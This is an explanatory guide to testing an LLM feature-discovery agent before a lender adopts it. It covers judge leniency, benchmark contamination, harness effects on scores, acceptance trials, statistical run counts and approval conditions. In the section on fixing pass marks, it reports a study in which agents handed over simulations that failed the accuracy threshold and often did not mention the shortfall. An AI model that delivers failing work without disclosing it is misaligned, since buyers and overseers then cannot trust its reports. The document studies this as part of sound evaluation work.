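The evidence on how well LLM judges agree with people comes mostly from related tasks, and it is mixed. Bean and colleagues used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, to screen papers for their review, and it achieved an F1 score of 84 percent against human labels on 50 papers. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, the supervised agents flagged 200 broken tasks and the engineers flagged 249. They differed most on tests that checked too little, which the engineers picked as the main fault in 9.4 percent of all tasks and the agents in 4.1 percent. In the study of agents with opposing beliefs about immigration,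 an AI reviewer was more lenient than the human reviewers, although the humans saw only a sample of the analyses.

A lenient judge can distort a score badly even if it usually agrees with people. Let p be the agent's true precision, t the share of true findings that the judge accepts, and f the share of false findings that it accepts. The precision that the benchmark reports is then

a = p·t + (1 − p)·f

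Suppose only 30 percent of an agent's findings are true, and the judge accepts 95 percent of the true ones and 25 percent of the false ones. The reported precision is 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.46. This judge gives the correct verdict 81 percent of the time, which sounds respectable, but it has raised the agent's precision from 30 to 46 percent. Someone who knows t and f can undo the error:

p = (a − f)/(t − f)

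Here that gives (0.46 − 0.25)/(0.95 − 0.25) = 0.30. People have to mark a sample of the same findings to measure t and f. The International Network recommends checking automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. A buyer should ask for both error rates, because a single agreement figure doesn't show which way the judge errs.

### Answers in the training data

LLMs are trained on huge amounts of public text, which may include a benchmark's questions and answers, a problem called contamination. OpenAI began to suspect it when GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, solved 31 SWE-bench problems that the company considered almost impossible. One of them required a setting called "edit_only" that the problem description didn't specify. The model's reasoning showed that it had information about the setting from a later version of the software.

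OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every problem for up to 15 turns, trying to draw out details they could only have remembered. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced parts of a problem's description and the exact fix when given the problem's ID number. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and GPT-5.2 also recalled a fix. All three had seen at least some of the problems in training. The audit doesn't show how many points this added to their scores.

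Feature discovery faces the same risk, because many benchmarks for it use public datasets. Several of the studies described earlier use the German credit applications, and an LLM may have read tutorials that explain which columns predict default. It can't have read anything about the lender's private loan book, so some of its apparent skill might disappear there.

A supplier could test for contamination by keeping the column names and changing the relationships in the data, as OpenHypBench does. An agent that relies on memory will then report patterns that are no longer there. This is better than giving the columns meaningless names and measuring how far the score falls, which would also remove legitimate help. For example, an agent that sees a column called "income" can use general knowledge about lending.

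Keeping the test data secret also works. Max Fenkell of Scale AI argues in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests. Scale AI makes benchmarks and has an interest in selling new ones, but the SWE-bench audit supports him. In July 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began a programme that tests models on data their developers can't see. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*, organisations can submit their own datasets and tasks and receive results for leading models. The first round covers models that handle both images and text, in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so it won't help the lender yet. Results for a model alone also wouldn't cover the supplier's harness.

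### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, in which an agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. Scores depend on how many actions the agent needs compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, published results for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, with two harnesses. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and cost of each run. The table shows some of the runs, with costs rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

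| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort, so the harness affected its score more than the effort setting did.

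Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old messages raised the score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support the same conclusion.

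Both of Astra's scores are correct, but they measure different things. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and the adapter to see what a model can do with its developer's own tools. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives only the adapter score, 99.9 percent, in its opening summary. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW itself, compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the standard harness. The like-for-like comparison uses Astra's standard harness score of 62.7 percent, which is still a very large improvement over 7.8 percent.

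A feature-discovery agent is also likely to depend on its memory. FAMOSE, the Amazon agent, can take up to 200 steps in a run. If its harness deleted old results to save space, the agent might again propose features it had already rejected. The lender should therefore ask for scores from the product as sold, with the model version, harness version and effort setting, because the model developer's score is not a test of the supplier's product.

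### From the benchmark's data to the lender's

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the benchmark's questions, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is harder to estimate precisely because a different set of questions would have given a different score. NIST compared 22 models and found that some pairs differed clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

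AstaBench includes 239 test problems from DiscoveryBench. If an agent solves 40 percent of them, the 95 percent confidence interval for its success rate on similar problems runs from about 34 to 46 percent, and it is wider if several problems share a dataset. Another agent that solves 43 percent may therefore be no better.

An average score can also hide how an agent fails. In NIST's data, a group of models averaged about 83 percent both on word problems about tables and on logic problems. Compared with the logic problems, their results on the table problems varied less when they repeated the same question, but more from one question to another. The lender would prefer this pattern, because analysts can search for thresholds themselves if an agent always misses them, but they can't plan around an agent that misses something different each time.

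Even generalized accuracy covers only questions like those in the benchmark, and no formula can show that a lender's loan book belongs to that population. For example, FAMOSE's slight average gain in AUC did not extend to the two datasets most like the lender's. The lender should ask for results on each dataset and look first at those with a similar number of rows and columns and a similarly rare outcome. If the supplier has no such results, the average is little more than a guess at how well the agent would do on the lender's loans.

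### Which criteria the benchmarks cover

Łabędzki and colleagues, who ran the supply-chain simulation, compared 23 benchmarks for data and programming agents. Most test whether an agent can write working code, build an accurate model or answer a question with one right answer. The researchers found none devoted to the whole process of exploring data, from describing it to explaining its patterns. The table shows four of the benchmarks closest to the lender's needs, along with DiscoveryBench.

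| Benchmark | What the agent does | Tasks | Scoring | Criterion it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSBench (February 2025) | General data science work | 540 | Similarity to the right answer, success rate and gap in model performance | None directly |
| DABstep (June 2025) | Answers questions that need several steps, from real company work | Over 450 | Program compares the answer with the key | Trustworthiness, but only whether calculations are right |
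| DiscoveryBench (2025 version in AstaBench) | Finds and verifies hypotheses in data | 239 | LLM judge | Trustworthiness (findings are real) |
| InsightEval (November 2025) | Looks for insights in data | 100 | Precision, recall and novelty | Trustworthiness (findings are real) and coverage |
| DAComp (December 2025) | Handles data work from preparation to open-ended analysis | 210 | Running the code, and an LLM judge for open-ended tasks | Trustworthiness, in part |

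Scores on these benchmarks go out of date with each new model, so a buyer should check a current leaderboard. AstaBench's leaderboard also records costs and which tools each agent used. Without that information, a high score may only mean that an agent had a better search tool or made more attempts. Bragg and colleagues tested 57 agents in 2025 and concluded that AI was still far from solving research assistance as a whole.

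Five tests described in earlier sections come closer to feature discovery.

| Test | Best result | Model | Criterion it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| LATTEArena (June 2026) | Average accuracy gain of 0.13 points in AutoGluon | GPT-4o | Trustworthiness (gains are real) |
| TruthInsightBench | 60.3 out of 100 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Trustworthiness (evidence for findings) |
| Supply-chain simulation (May 2026) | Average Jaccard index of 0.875 | GPT-5.4, extra-high effort | Trustworthiness (runs agree) and coverage |
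| OpenHypBench (October 2026) | Precision 0.47, coverage 0.51 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Trustworthiness (findings are real) and coverage |
| Cover letters (2026) | 16 of 16 planted signals found and aptly named | GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 | Interpretability and coverage |

Interpretability is the least measured of the three criteria. Only the cover-letter test checks whether a feature's name matches what it measures, and it uses a single artificial dataset. Repeatability is the next least measured, because it is a main result only in the supply-chain test.

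This is probably because some things are much easier to score automatically than others. A program can quickly compare two numbers, but people need time to find out whether "job stability" misleads an applicant. Bean and colleagues found that 81.3 percent of benchmarks relied at least partly on exact matches with a stored answer. The International Network warns that automation can lead testers to measure what a machine can easily score instead of what they want to know. A lender that chose its agent by published scores alone would therefore learn least about whether the terms in its refusal letters mislead applicants, which is what matters most in those letters.

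### Results for superseded models

LATTEArena reports poor results with GPT-4o, but an agent built on a 2026 model may still work. Models can improve suddenly, as they did on ARC-AGI-3, where GPT-5.5 scored 0.4 percent, GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8 percent and GPT-6 Astra 62.7 percent with the standard harness.

Progress on puzzle games isn't evidence of progress on loan records, and not all of a model's properties improve at the same pace. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which draws on the reliability study by Rabanser and colleagues, warns deployers not to assume that a more capable model is more reliable.

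The cause of an old failure is a better guide than its date to whether a newer model will fail the same way. GPT-4o-mini's tendency toward simple formulas came from the model itself, and a later model may not share it, so the lender should check for it in its own tests. Other failures, such as overfitting to the validation loans, come largely from the procedure and can affect any model, so findings about them remain useful long after the tested model is gone.

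Good results for old models need the same care. The supplier may have switched to a cheaper model or changed its prompts since the test. Until someone repeats the test with the current product, the lender should not count the old score towards a pass mark or hold it against the agent.

### The case for relying on benchmarks

A small lender might still reasonably prefer a published score to its own test. The tests in the previous sections need a statistician, several reviewers and weeks of work. The lender could also get them wrong. Expert engineers checked 500 coding problems and still left dozens of faults, so one analyst who plants 20 signals in a loan file will make mistakes too, and nobody outside the company will find them. Outsiders can check a public benchmark for errors, which is how they found the faults in SWE-bench.

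A public benchmark can also be more independent than a buyer's own test. A manager who wants the agent may unintentionally choose easy test signals, whereas the benchmark existed before the sale. A benchmark can compare dozens of agents on the same tasks, while a local test of one agent doesn't show whether another would have done better.

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduced the draft guidance AI 800-2 in January 2026, says such evaluations may be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but can't meet every evaluation objective. The draft guidance is voluntary and covers AI agents as well as models.

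The cost argument is strong for tests that need many people, but weaker for the most important checks. A run on shuffled loans costs about the same as a normal run and needs no planted signals. Recording when each column becomes available takes staff time, but no benchmark could replace that work. If one false feature costs $90,000, as in the earlier example, preventing one would save enough to fund a lot of testing.

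The independence of a benchmark score depends on who runs the benchmark. A supplier can run a public test 20 times, tune the harness to it and publish the best score. The lender can get some of the same independence by having someone with no stake in the purchase design its local test. Comparability is the best reason to use benchmarks, but scores are comparable only if the harness, effort and scoring are the same or the differences are known. The comparison of 99.9 with 7.8 percent did not meet this condition.

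US government buyers use both kinds of evidence. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* reports that NIST will help the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, choose and interpret benchmarks and test models in real federal workflows.

### How to use a score

Benchmarks are most useful for excluding candidates. If the lender is considering five agents, it can drop any that scores clearly below another on a relevant benchmark under the same conditions, or that does worse than a conventional tool such as OpenFE. The difference should exceed the margin of error, because small gaps may come from faulty answers or chance. An agent with a high score still has to pass the local test before the lender approves it.

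Published scores can also show which kinds of pattern the local test should focus on. For example, the poor results on OpenHypBench for thresholds and subgroup patterns are a good reason to plant many of both in the lender's own data.

A relevant score can also serve as a first estimate. Suppose a supplier's agent has a precision of 0.47 on OpenHypBench. With the costs from the earlier calculation, adopting features without review would require a precision of 0.9, so the lender can rule that out before running any tests. Adopting them with review would require a reviewer who catches about 95 percent of false features. Using the agent only for suggestions would require a precision of just 0.09, so it looks promising for that use.

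Local results should quickly outweigh this estimate. The lender might decide that the benchmark is worth as much as ten findings of its own. If 30 of 40 findings in a local test with known answers are true, the combined estimate is

(10 × 0.47 + 30)/(10 + 40) = 0.69

compared with 0.75 from the local test alone. After 400 local findings at the same rate, the combined estimate would be 0.74, so the benchmark would hardly matter. The weight of ten is a judgement, and the lender should lower it if it doubts any of the five assumptions.

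Whether a benchmark can replace a local test depends on the level of use.

| Level of use | What a benchmark may replace |
|---|---|
| Suggestion | The local tests of coverage and precision, if the score comes from the current product |
| Reviewed adoption | The local coverage test, but only if independent testers ran the same product on secret or newly generated loan data that resemble the lender's |
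| Automatic adoption | Nothing |

At every level, some checks have to use the lender's own data. No benchmark contains the "employment status" column that the lender's staff update after a missed payment, or shows whether the number of digital contact channels is a proxy for age among the lender's applicants. A supplier with an excellent score should readily agree to these checks, and a refusal would be a good reason to choose another supplier.

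## Run an acceptance trial and decide

An acceptance trial tests one fixed version of the agent against the alternatives and ends with a decision about how the lender may use it. The lender should take the steps in this order:

1. Freeze the model version, effort setting, harness and prompts.
2. Write down the pass marks and the cost of each kind of error.
3. Assemble the test data: copies of the loans with planted signals, a copy with shuffled outcomes, and a sealed file of recent loans.
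4. Run the agent repeatedly, and run the alternatives on the same data.
5. Have people judge the findings without knowing where each one came from.
6. Compare the agent with the alternatives.
7. Decide on a level of use.

Companies that buy simulation models from engineering offices follow a similar procedure. In *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models*, Frochte and Schmidt (2026) applied it to AI agents. They gave 16 LLMs descriptions and measurements of devices, such as a battery-driven motor, and asked for working simulations built from standard components. Two agents, Opus 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, solved all four artificial tasks in every run.

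### Freeze the product and fix the pass marks

Frochte and Schmidt treated each LLM, together with its harness and settings, as a single supplier. The lender should do the same and restart the trial if the supplier changes any part of the product. The lender also needs a rule for failed runs. Frochte and Schmidt replaced runs that ended for outside reasons, such as an account running out of credit, but counted every failure that the agent or its harness caused.

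*Acceptance-Test-Driven Evaluation Protocols for Business-Centric LLM Systems* (2026) recommends writing the acceptance criteria before building anything. A buyer should at least write them before seeing any results. If the trial reveals a fault that nobody thought to test for, the lender can add a check, as Frochte and Schmidt did, as long as it applies the check to every candidate. It shouldn't loosen a pass mark that an agent has just missed.

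The lender should tell the agent any pass mark that the agent can check. In 46 of the failed runs, Frochte and Schmidt could compare the simulation with the agent's own fitting data, and in 40 of these the simulation missed the accuracy threshold even on that data. The agents delivered the work anyway, though about half of the reports for these runs mentioned the discrepancy. When the researchers stated the threshold in the task, the agents checked their results against it and more deliveries passed. The lender could therefore state the minimum gain on the validation loans in the prompt, but must not reveal the planted signals.

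The sealed file should contain the newest loans that have had time to default, so that one test covers both new borrowers and a later period. The file can't be reused after a failed trial, so the lender should seal a second one at the start.

### Compare the agent with what the lender could do instead

The lender has other ways to find useful features. It already employs analysts, it can download a conventional feature-engineering tool for free, and it can paste its column names into a chatbot. If one of these finds the same features as the agent, the agent adds cost and risk for no benefit, even if it improves the default model.

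The direct query is an important baseline because it shows whether the harness adds anything to the model. In *Searching for What Matters*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an F1 score of 0.24 when queried directly, without running any code. The basic agent loop ReAct scored 0.11 with the same model. AutoDiscovery, an agent that searches for surprising results, scored 0.27 but took 41 minutes per task instead of 12. Claude Code scored 0.35 and HypAgent 0.49. A buyer who tested only ReAct would not have learned that a single query to the same model scored higher.

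The evidence on whether LLMs beat conventional tools is mixed. In the tests by Hao and colleagues, mostly with GPT-4o, only two of 22 LLM configurations had a higher average test gain than the conventional tool Autofeat on classification tasks, which include predicting default. When the task was to predict a number, Autofeat didn't help at all, while 21 of the 22 configurations reduced test error. *Human-LLM Collaborative Feature Engineering for Tabular Data* (2026), also using GPT-4o, reports that LLM methods generally beat OpenFE, another conventional tool, on 13 classification datasets. The lender can't tell from these results which would do better on its loans, so it has to run the comparison.

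An agent may not outperform human analysts. *AutoQual* (Lan, Feng et al., 2025) tested an agent that discovers features in text. On a dataset about persuasive arguments, predictions from the agent's features had a rank correlation of 0.432 with the true scores, compared with 0.447 for predictions from hand-designed features.

Each source should submit the same number of proposals, because a longer list usually has higher coverage. *Searching for What Matters* reports higher coverage when an LLM saw XGBoost's column ranking, but attributes this mainly to the LLM making more proposals. The lender should also give its analysts the same data as the agent and a realistic amount of time, since comparing 30 pooled runs of the agent with one analyst's morning of work would be unfair.

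### How many runs

If an agent fails in a share f of its runs, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is

(1 − f)^n

To show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below f, the lender needs enough clean runs that an agent with failure rate f would have at most a 5 percent chance of completing them all without a failure. The table uses this one-sided calculation.

| Successes without a failure | What they show about the success rate |
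|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | Above 55% |
| 10 of 10 | Above 74% |
| 29 of 29 | Above 90% |
| 59 of 59 | Above 95% |
| 299 of 299 | Above 99% |

Five successes in a row therefore rule out only an agent that fails about half the time or more. To show a failure rate below 5 percent, the lender needs 59 runs without a failure, or 93 runs if one of them fails. To show a rate below 1 percent, it needs 299 runs without a failure.

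The textbook formula for a confidence interval is unreliable in small trials. For five successes in five runs, it gives an interval from 100 to 100 percent, which wrongly implies that the agent never fails. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead. The two-sided intervals in this section are Wilson intervals.

*DUCTILE* (Pradas-Gómez, Brahma and Isaksson, 2026) compares such run counts with the standards for aircraft materials, but recommends only three runs during development and at least ten before deployment, with more for critical or autonomous uses. It accepts the lower numbers because an engineer still checks the output. That reasoning also applies to an agent that makes suggestions to analysts, but not to one whose features are adopted automatically without anyone checking them.

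*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) adds a third verdict to pass and fail. The agent passes if the whole confidence interval for its success rate is above the pass mark, and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the result is inconclusive. For example, 45 successes in 50 runs is a success rate of 90 percent, which is above a pass mark of 85 percent, but the interval runs from 79 to 96 percent, so the lender needs more runs before it can decide.

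Sequential testing can reduce the number of runs needed. After each run, the tester divides the probability of the results so far with a good agent by their probability with a bad one, and stops once the ratio is high or low enough. Suppose a good agent succeeds in 95 percent of runs and a bad one in 80 percent. If the lender accepts a 5 percent risk of passing the bad agent and a 10 percent risk of failing the good one, 17 successes in a row end the trial with a pass, and failures in the first two runs end it with a fail. A trial of fixed length would need about 45 runs. Bhardwaj reports that sequential testing cut the number of runs by 78 percent in his experiments. The lender must set the stopping rule beforehand, because a bad agent will pass too often if the lender keeps running it until the score looks good.

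### Many runs on one dataset are not many datasets

Suppose the agent succeeds in 50 of 50 runs on the lender's personal loans. This shows a success rate above 94 percent on those loans. It is very weak evidence that the agent will succeed on mortgages, because all 50 runs used one dataset, and success on the only dataset tested is compatible with an agent that succeeds on only 5 percent of datasets.

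Frochte and Schmidt found that an agent's reliability can vary widely from one task to the next. In 17 of their 36 combinations of an agent and an artificial task, every run reached the accuracy threshold. In six no run did, and in 13 the results were mixed. Six of the agents solved at least one task every time but gave mixed results on others, so a buyer who tested one of them only on its best task would have seen a perfect record. Similarly, the agent that Pradas-Gómez and colleagues tested at GKN Aerospace passed all ten runs, but every run used the same scenario.

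A standard formula shows how much repeated runs are worth. If a tester makes k runs on each of d datasets, and ρ is the correlation between results on the same dataset, the runs carry as much information as

d·k / (1 + (k − 1)·ρ)

independent ones. Ten runs on each of five datasets make 50 runs. If ρ is 0.5, they are worth about nine. *Searching for What Matters* handles the problem by resampling whole tasks when it calculates its confidence intervals.

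The lender's five copies with planted signals are not independent datasets either, because they contain the same borrowers. They measure how well the agent finds signals in this loan book, which is what the lender needs to know for now. The approval should therefore cover personal loans only, and the lender should run another trial before it uses the agent on mortgages.

### Judge the findings blind

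People may judge a feature differently if they know it came from an expensive new agent or from a colleague. Frochte and Schmidt had the designer of a real magnetic switch assess seven simulations of it without knowing which LLM had built each one. The lender should likewise mix the proposals from all four sources and remove anything that identifies where each came from.

Judges can often tell where a proposal came from by its style, because OpenFE produces bare formulas while an LLM adds a confident paragraph about borrower behaviour. An assistant who isn't judging the features should therefore rewrite every proposal in the same format. People other than the judges should test whether names match code, because that test has to use the original names. At least two judges should independently assess some of the same proposals, so the lender can see how often they disagree.

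The judges use the sealed loans and the other checks to decide which features are sound. The trial also tests the reviewers, so they see only what they would see in normal work. They don't know that the tester has hidden 50 false features and 50 sound ones among the proposals. The false ones should include leaked columns, chance patterns and features with misleading names.

### Gates or a weighted total

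A gate is a pass mark that the agent must meet whatever its other scores are. The alternative, a weighted total, lets a high score on one check make up for a low score on another, which can hide a serious failure. Suppose the reviewers catch 46 of the 50 false features, and the four they miss are the only leaked columns. Their 92 percent score would hide that they missed every case of the most damaging fault.

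Frochte and Schmidt found an example in an agent's simulation of the battery-driven motor. The simulation used only permitted components, its error was 1.03 times the measurement noise, and it passed five further experiments that the agent had never seen. But it described a machine that took in 32.9 kJ of electrical energy and delivered 62.1 kJ of mechanical energy, which is physically impossible. The agent had fitted two separate values for what should have been a single constant. Comparing power in with power out exposed the error, which more measurements of the same kind would not have done. A total score weighted mostly toward accuracy would have ranked this simulation among the best.

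One objection to gates is that they discard useful agents. An agent that finds excellent features fails if it falls just short on repeatability, while a mediocre agent that barely passes every gate is accepted. A good agent can also fail by chance: if it has a 5 percent risk of failing each of ten independent gates, it has about a 40 percent risk of failing at least one.

This is a good argument against using one set of gates for every purpose, but it is much weaker if failing a gate moves an agent to a lower level of use instead of ruling it out entirely. The table applies the pass marks from the earlier sections to each level.

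| Gate | Suggestion | Reviewed adoption | Automatic adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked columns | None | None | None |
| Precision | Above 9% | High enough for the reviewers' measured catch rate | Above 90% |
| Agreement between pooled runs | No mark | Jaccard index of at least 0.8 | Jaccard index of at least 0.8 |
| Planted signals found | No mark | 80 of 100, and 14 of 20 of each kind | 80 of 100, and 14 of 20 of each kind |
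| Names and proxies | Checked when an analyst adopts a feature | Every feature passes | Every feature passes |

An agent whose findings are excellent but not repeatable can still make suggestions. If a result is inconclusive, the lender can pay for more runs before moving the agent down. Weighted totals are useful for choosing among agents that have passed every gate, because by then a low score on one check makes an agent less attractive but not dangerous.

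### The lender's decision

In the hypothetical lender's trial, each of the four sources submits 40 proposals, and the judges find that 24 of the agent's proposals hold up.

| Source | Proposals | Hold up | Hold up and found by no other source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 40 | 24 | 9 |
| Analysts | 40 | 26 | 11 |
| OpenFE | 40 | 20 | 3 |
| One direct LLM query | 40 | 14 | 1 |

The agent's precision is 0.60, with a 95 percent interval of about 0.45 to 0.74. It is probably more precise than the direct query, although the difference could be from 3 to 44 percentage points. The trial is too small to show whether the agent or the analysts are more precise. The best reason to use the agent is in the last column. It found nine sound features that no other method found, and these are worth having even if the analysts are just as precise.

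None of the agent's 40 proposals used a leaked column, but by the earlier formula, the true rate could still be as high as 7 percent.

The reviewers catch 46 of the 50 hidden false features, or 92 percent, and the four misses are spread over different kinds of fault. They pass 45 of the 50 sound features, which matches the 90 percent assumed in the earlier cost calculation. With the same amounts as before ($10,000 gained from a true feature, $90,000 lost on a false one and $2,000 per review), the break-even formula gives these results.

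| If the agent's true precision is | Reviewers must catch | Average value per proposal if they catch 92% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 96% | −$1,910 |
| 0.60 | 91% | +$520 |
| 0.74 | 80% | +$2,790 |

At the measured values, reviewed adoption makes a small profit, because the catch rate of 92 percent is just above the required 91 percent. But that margin is too small to rely on. If the agent's precision is really 0.45, reviewed adoption loses money. The catch rate is also uncertain, with an interval from 81 to 97 percent. If it is really 81 percent, the lender loses about $3,400 per proposal even with a precision of 0.60.

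The lender therefore approves the agent for suggestions, because even the low estimate of 45 percent is far above the required 9 percent. It doesn't yet approve reviewed adoption, and it rules out automatic adoption.

Repeating the trial with the same agent and reviewers would be a slow way to change this. If the true catch rate is 92 percent, the lender would need about 3,100 hidden false features to show that the rate exceeds 91 percent. The lender would do better to widen that margin in one of two ways.

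The first option is to raise the agent's precision, for example by keeping only features that more of the pooled runs found. The lender would then test the stricter agent on the second sealed file. If 96 of 120 proposals were confirmed and the reviewers caught 92 of 100 false features, precision would be at least 0.72 and the catch rate at least 85 percent, taking the low end of each interval. Reviewed adoption would still earn about $700 per proposal at those values, so the lender could approve it if the agent also passed the other gates.

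The second is to have another person review everything the first reviewer passes. If each catches 92 percent of false features and their mistakes are independent, only 0.6 percent get past both. Reviewed adoption would then earn about $400 per proposal even at a precision of 0.45, after subtracting the cost of the extra reviews and of the sound features the second reviewer wrongly rejects. But the same persuasive description may fool both reviewers, so the lender would have to test them as a pair.

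A manager could also reverse the decision without new evidence by leaving out the harm to refused applicants and counting only the lender's $15,000 loss on each false feature. At a precision of 0.60, the reviewers would then need to catch only 43 percent of false features. The lender can prevent this by using the costs it wrote down before the trial.

### A staged field trial

A trial on past loans can't show how a feature will work in daily use. AutoQual is one of the few feature-discovery agents with published results from live use. Meituan, a Chinese platform for restaurants and local services, used it to help show the most useful customer reviews first. The agent found five features, including whether a review gives actionable advice and whether it contains real examples. Staff added two more to identify promotional and AI-written reviews. Meituan then ran an A/B test, which assigns users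 at random to the old or the new version of a service.

Between 18 January and 7 February 2025, users spent 1.42 percent more time browsing reviews and viewed 0.79 percent more of them. The conversion rate among people who read reviews, roughly the share who went on to buy, rose by 0.27 percent. These gains are small, but they could be worth a lot of money on a platform with about a billion users.

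The result is encouraging but incomplete. Lan and colleagues give no confidence intervals or numbers of users. They also don't name the model that found the deployed features. Their other experiments used DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which came out months after the test. All seven features went live together, so the two that staff added may account for some of the gain. The comparison was with the existing ranking system, so the test doesn't show whether Meituan's own analysts or a single LLM query would have done as well. It also doesn't measure coverage, repeatability or precision, so one useless feature among the seven could easily go unnoticed if the other six worked.

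Meituan could test features on live users because a bad one would only have shown them a less helpful review, and the company could have switched it off at once. A lender should move more slowly. Once it has approved reviewed adoption, it can calculate the new score for every applicant while still deciding with the old one. This shows who would get a different decision, without affecting anyone. Next, it can use the new score for a small random share of borderline applicants, with a loan officer checking each refusal.

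The final stage takes much longer in lending. Meituan had its results in three weeks, but a borrower may take a year or more to default. If 5 percent of borrowers default under the old score and 4.5 percent under the new one, the lender would need about 28,000 loans in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A small lender may not make that many loans while one model is in use, so it will have to rely mainly on the trial with past loans.

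## Conditions to attach to an approval

The hypothetical lender has approved its agent to suggest features and may approve reviewed adoption after a second trial. Either approval should state what it covers and when it ends, because the evidence comes from one product, one loan book and one group of reviewers. It should also limit what the agent can access and name someone who can withdraw features the agent found.

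### What ends an approval

An approval covers the model version, effort setting, harness and prompts that passed the trial, on the same kind of data and at the same level of use.

| Change | What the lender does |
|---|---|
| New model version, effort setting, harness or prompt | Stops using the agent until it passes the short re-test below. Reviewed adoption needs a full trial. |
| New columns, such as credit bureau data | Checks their cut-off dates and repeats the coverage test |
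| New kind of loan, such as mortgages | Runs a new trial |
| Higher level of use | Applies the gates for that level |
| New reviewers, or more proposals per reviewer | Measures the reviewers' catch rate again |
| New use for an adopted feature, such as setting interest rates | Tests the feature for that use |
| Twelve months since the last full trial | Runs the trial again |

The change of use is easy to miss because the feature's code stays the same. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which covers the default model but not the agent, warns that using a model beyond its intended purpose adds uncertainty and risk. It recommends further analysis and a review of existing controls.

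Features already in use as frozen code can stay when the agent's approval ends, because their values no longer depend on the agent. Attributes extracted from text lose their approval when the LLM that labels them changes.

### Results can change with the model version

A lender may not know that its model has changed, because suppliers often offer a general name, such as "gpt-4o", that they can redirect to a newer version at any time. They often also offer dated versions, such as "gpt-4o-2024-11-20". *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (2025) recommends always using the dated version, recording it with every run, and changing it only through a formal process. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) reports that the typical error of a GPT model's predictions about materials changed within a day because of an undocumented update in November 2024.

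In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) measured how version changes affect essay grading. Twelve models graded 2,377 student essays, and the study compared five pairs of older and newer versions. In all five pairs, the newer version was consistently harsher or more lenient than the older one, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. If a school had changed versions between two years, its average could have fallen by 133 points even if the students wrote equally well.

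The same could happen to the lender's text attributes. If a new version labels more loan purposes as "urgent", applicants will seem riskier even though nothing about them has changed. The essay study is a good reason to re-test, although it is one researcher's preprint and doesn't show how much an update would change the features that an agent discovers.

An average score can also hide changes in individual answers. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) found that newer versions did not always improve or decline consistently across measures. The paper also warns that averages don't show whether a new version still gets right what the old one did. Three repeats with each Gemini model gave almost identical averages, so random variation could not explain the changes between versions. The lender should likewise repeat its tests and compare the two versions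 case by case.

A lender often cannot keep using the approved version of an LLM. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) found that ten of the 15 models named in its study were no longer available on 17 August 2026. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 partway through the essay study. A lender with enough computing power could run an open-weight model, which anyone can download. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) points out that the downloaded version stays fixed. A fixed version matters most for text attributes, which need an LLM every day. A lender that runs the agent only before a planned rebuild of the default model can re-test whichever version is available then.

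### A short re-test

The lender can take the re-test from the original trial:

1. Run the pooled procedure on one copy of the loans with 20 planted signals, four of each kind. The agent must find at least 14.
2. Run the agent on loans with shuffled outcomes. It must report no features.
3. Have someone compare the code of 20 proposed features with their names. No difference should be large enough to mislead an applicant.
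4. For text attributes, relabel the 200 cases that two people labelled in the trial. The new version must meet the same pass mark as in the trial, and no label should have become much more common.

Twenty signals are enough to detect a collapse in coverage but not a moderate decline. An agent that finds 85 percent of signals on average has a 98 percent chance of passing the first check. That chance is still 79 percent if its true coverage has fallen to 75 percent, and 25 percent if it has fallen to 60 percent. Sunkavalli found a similar limit when both versions graded the same 20 essays. This revealed four of the five changes, but detecting the smallest would have required about 100 essays.

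Passing the short re-test should therefore restore approval only for suggestions. The lender should use a different copy of the loans for each re-test, because anyone who knows which signals the agent missed could adjust the prompts to find them.

### More output, less review

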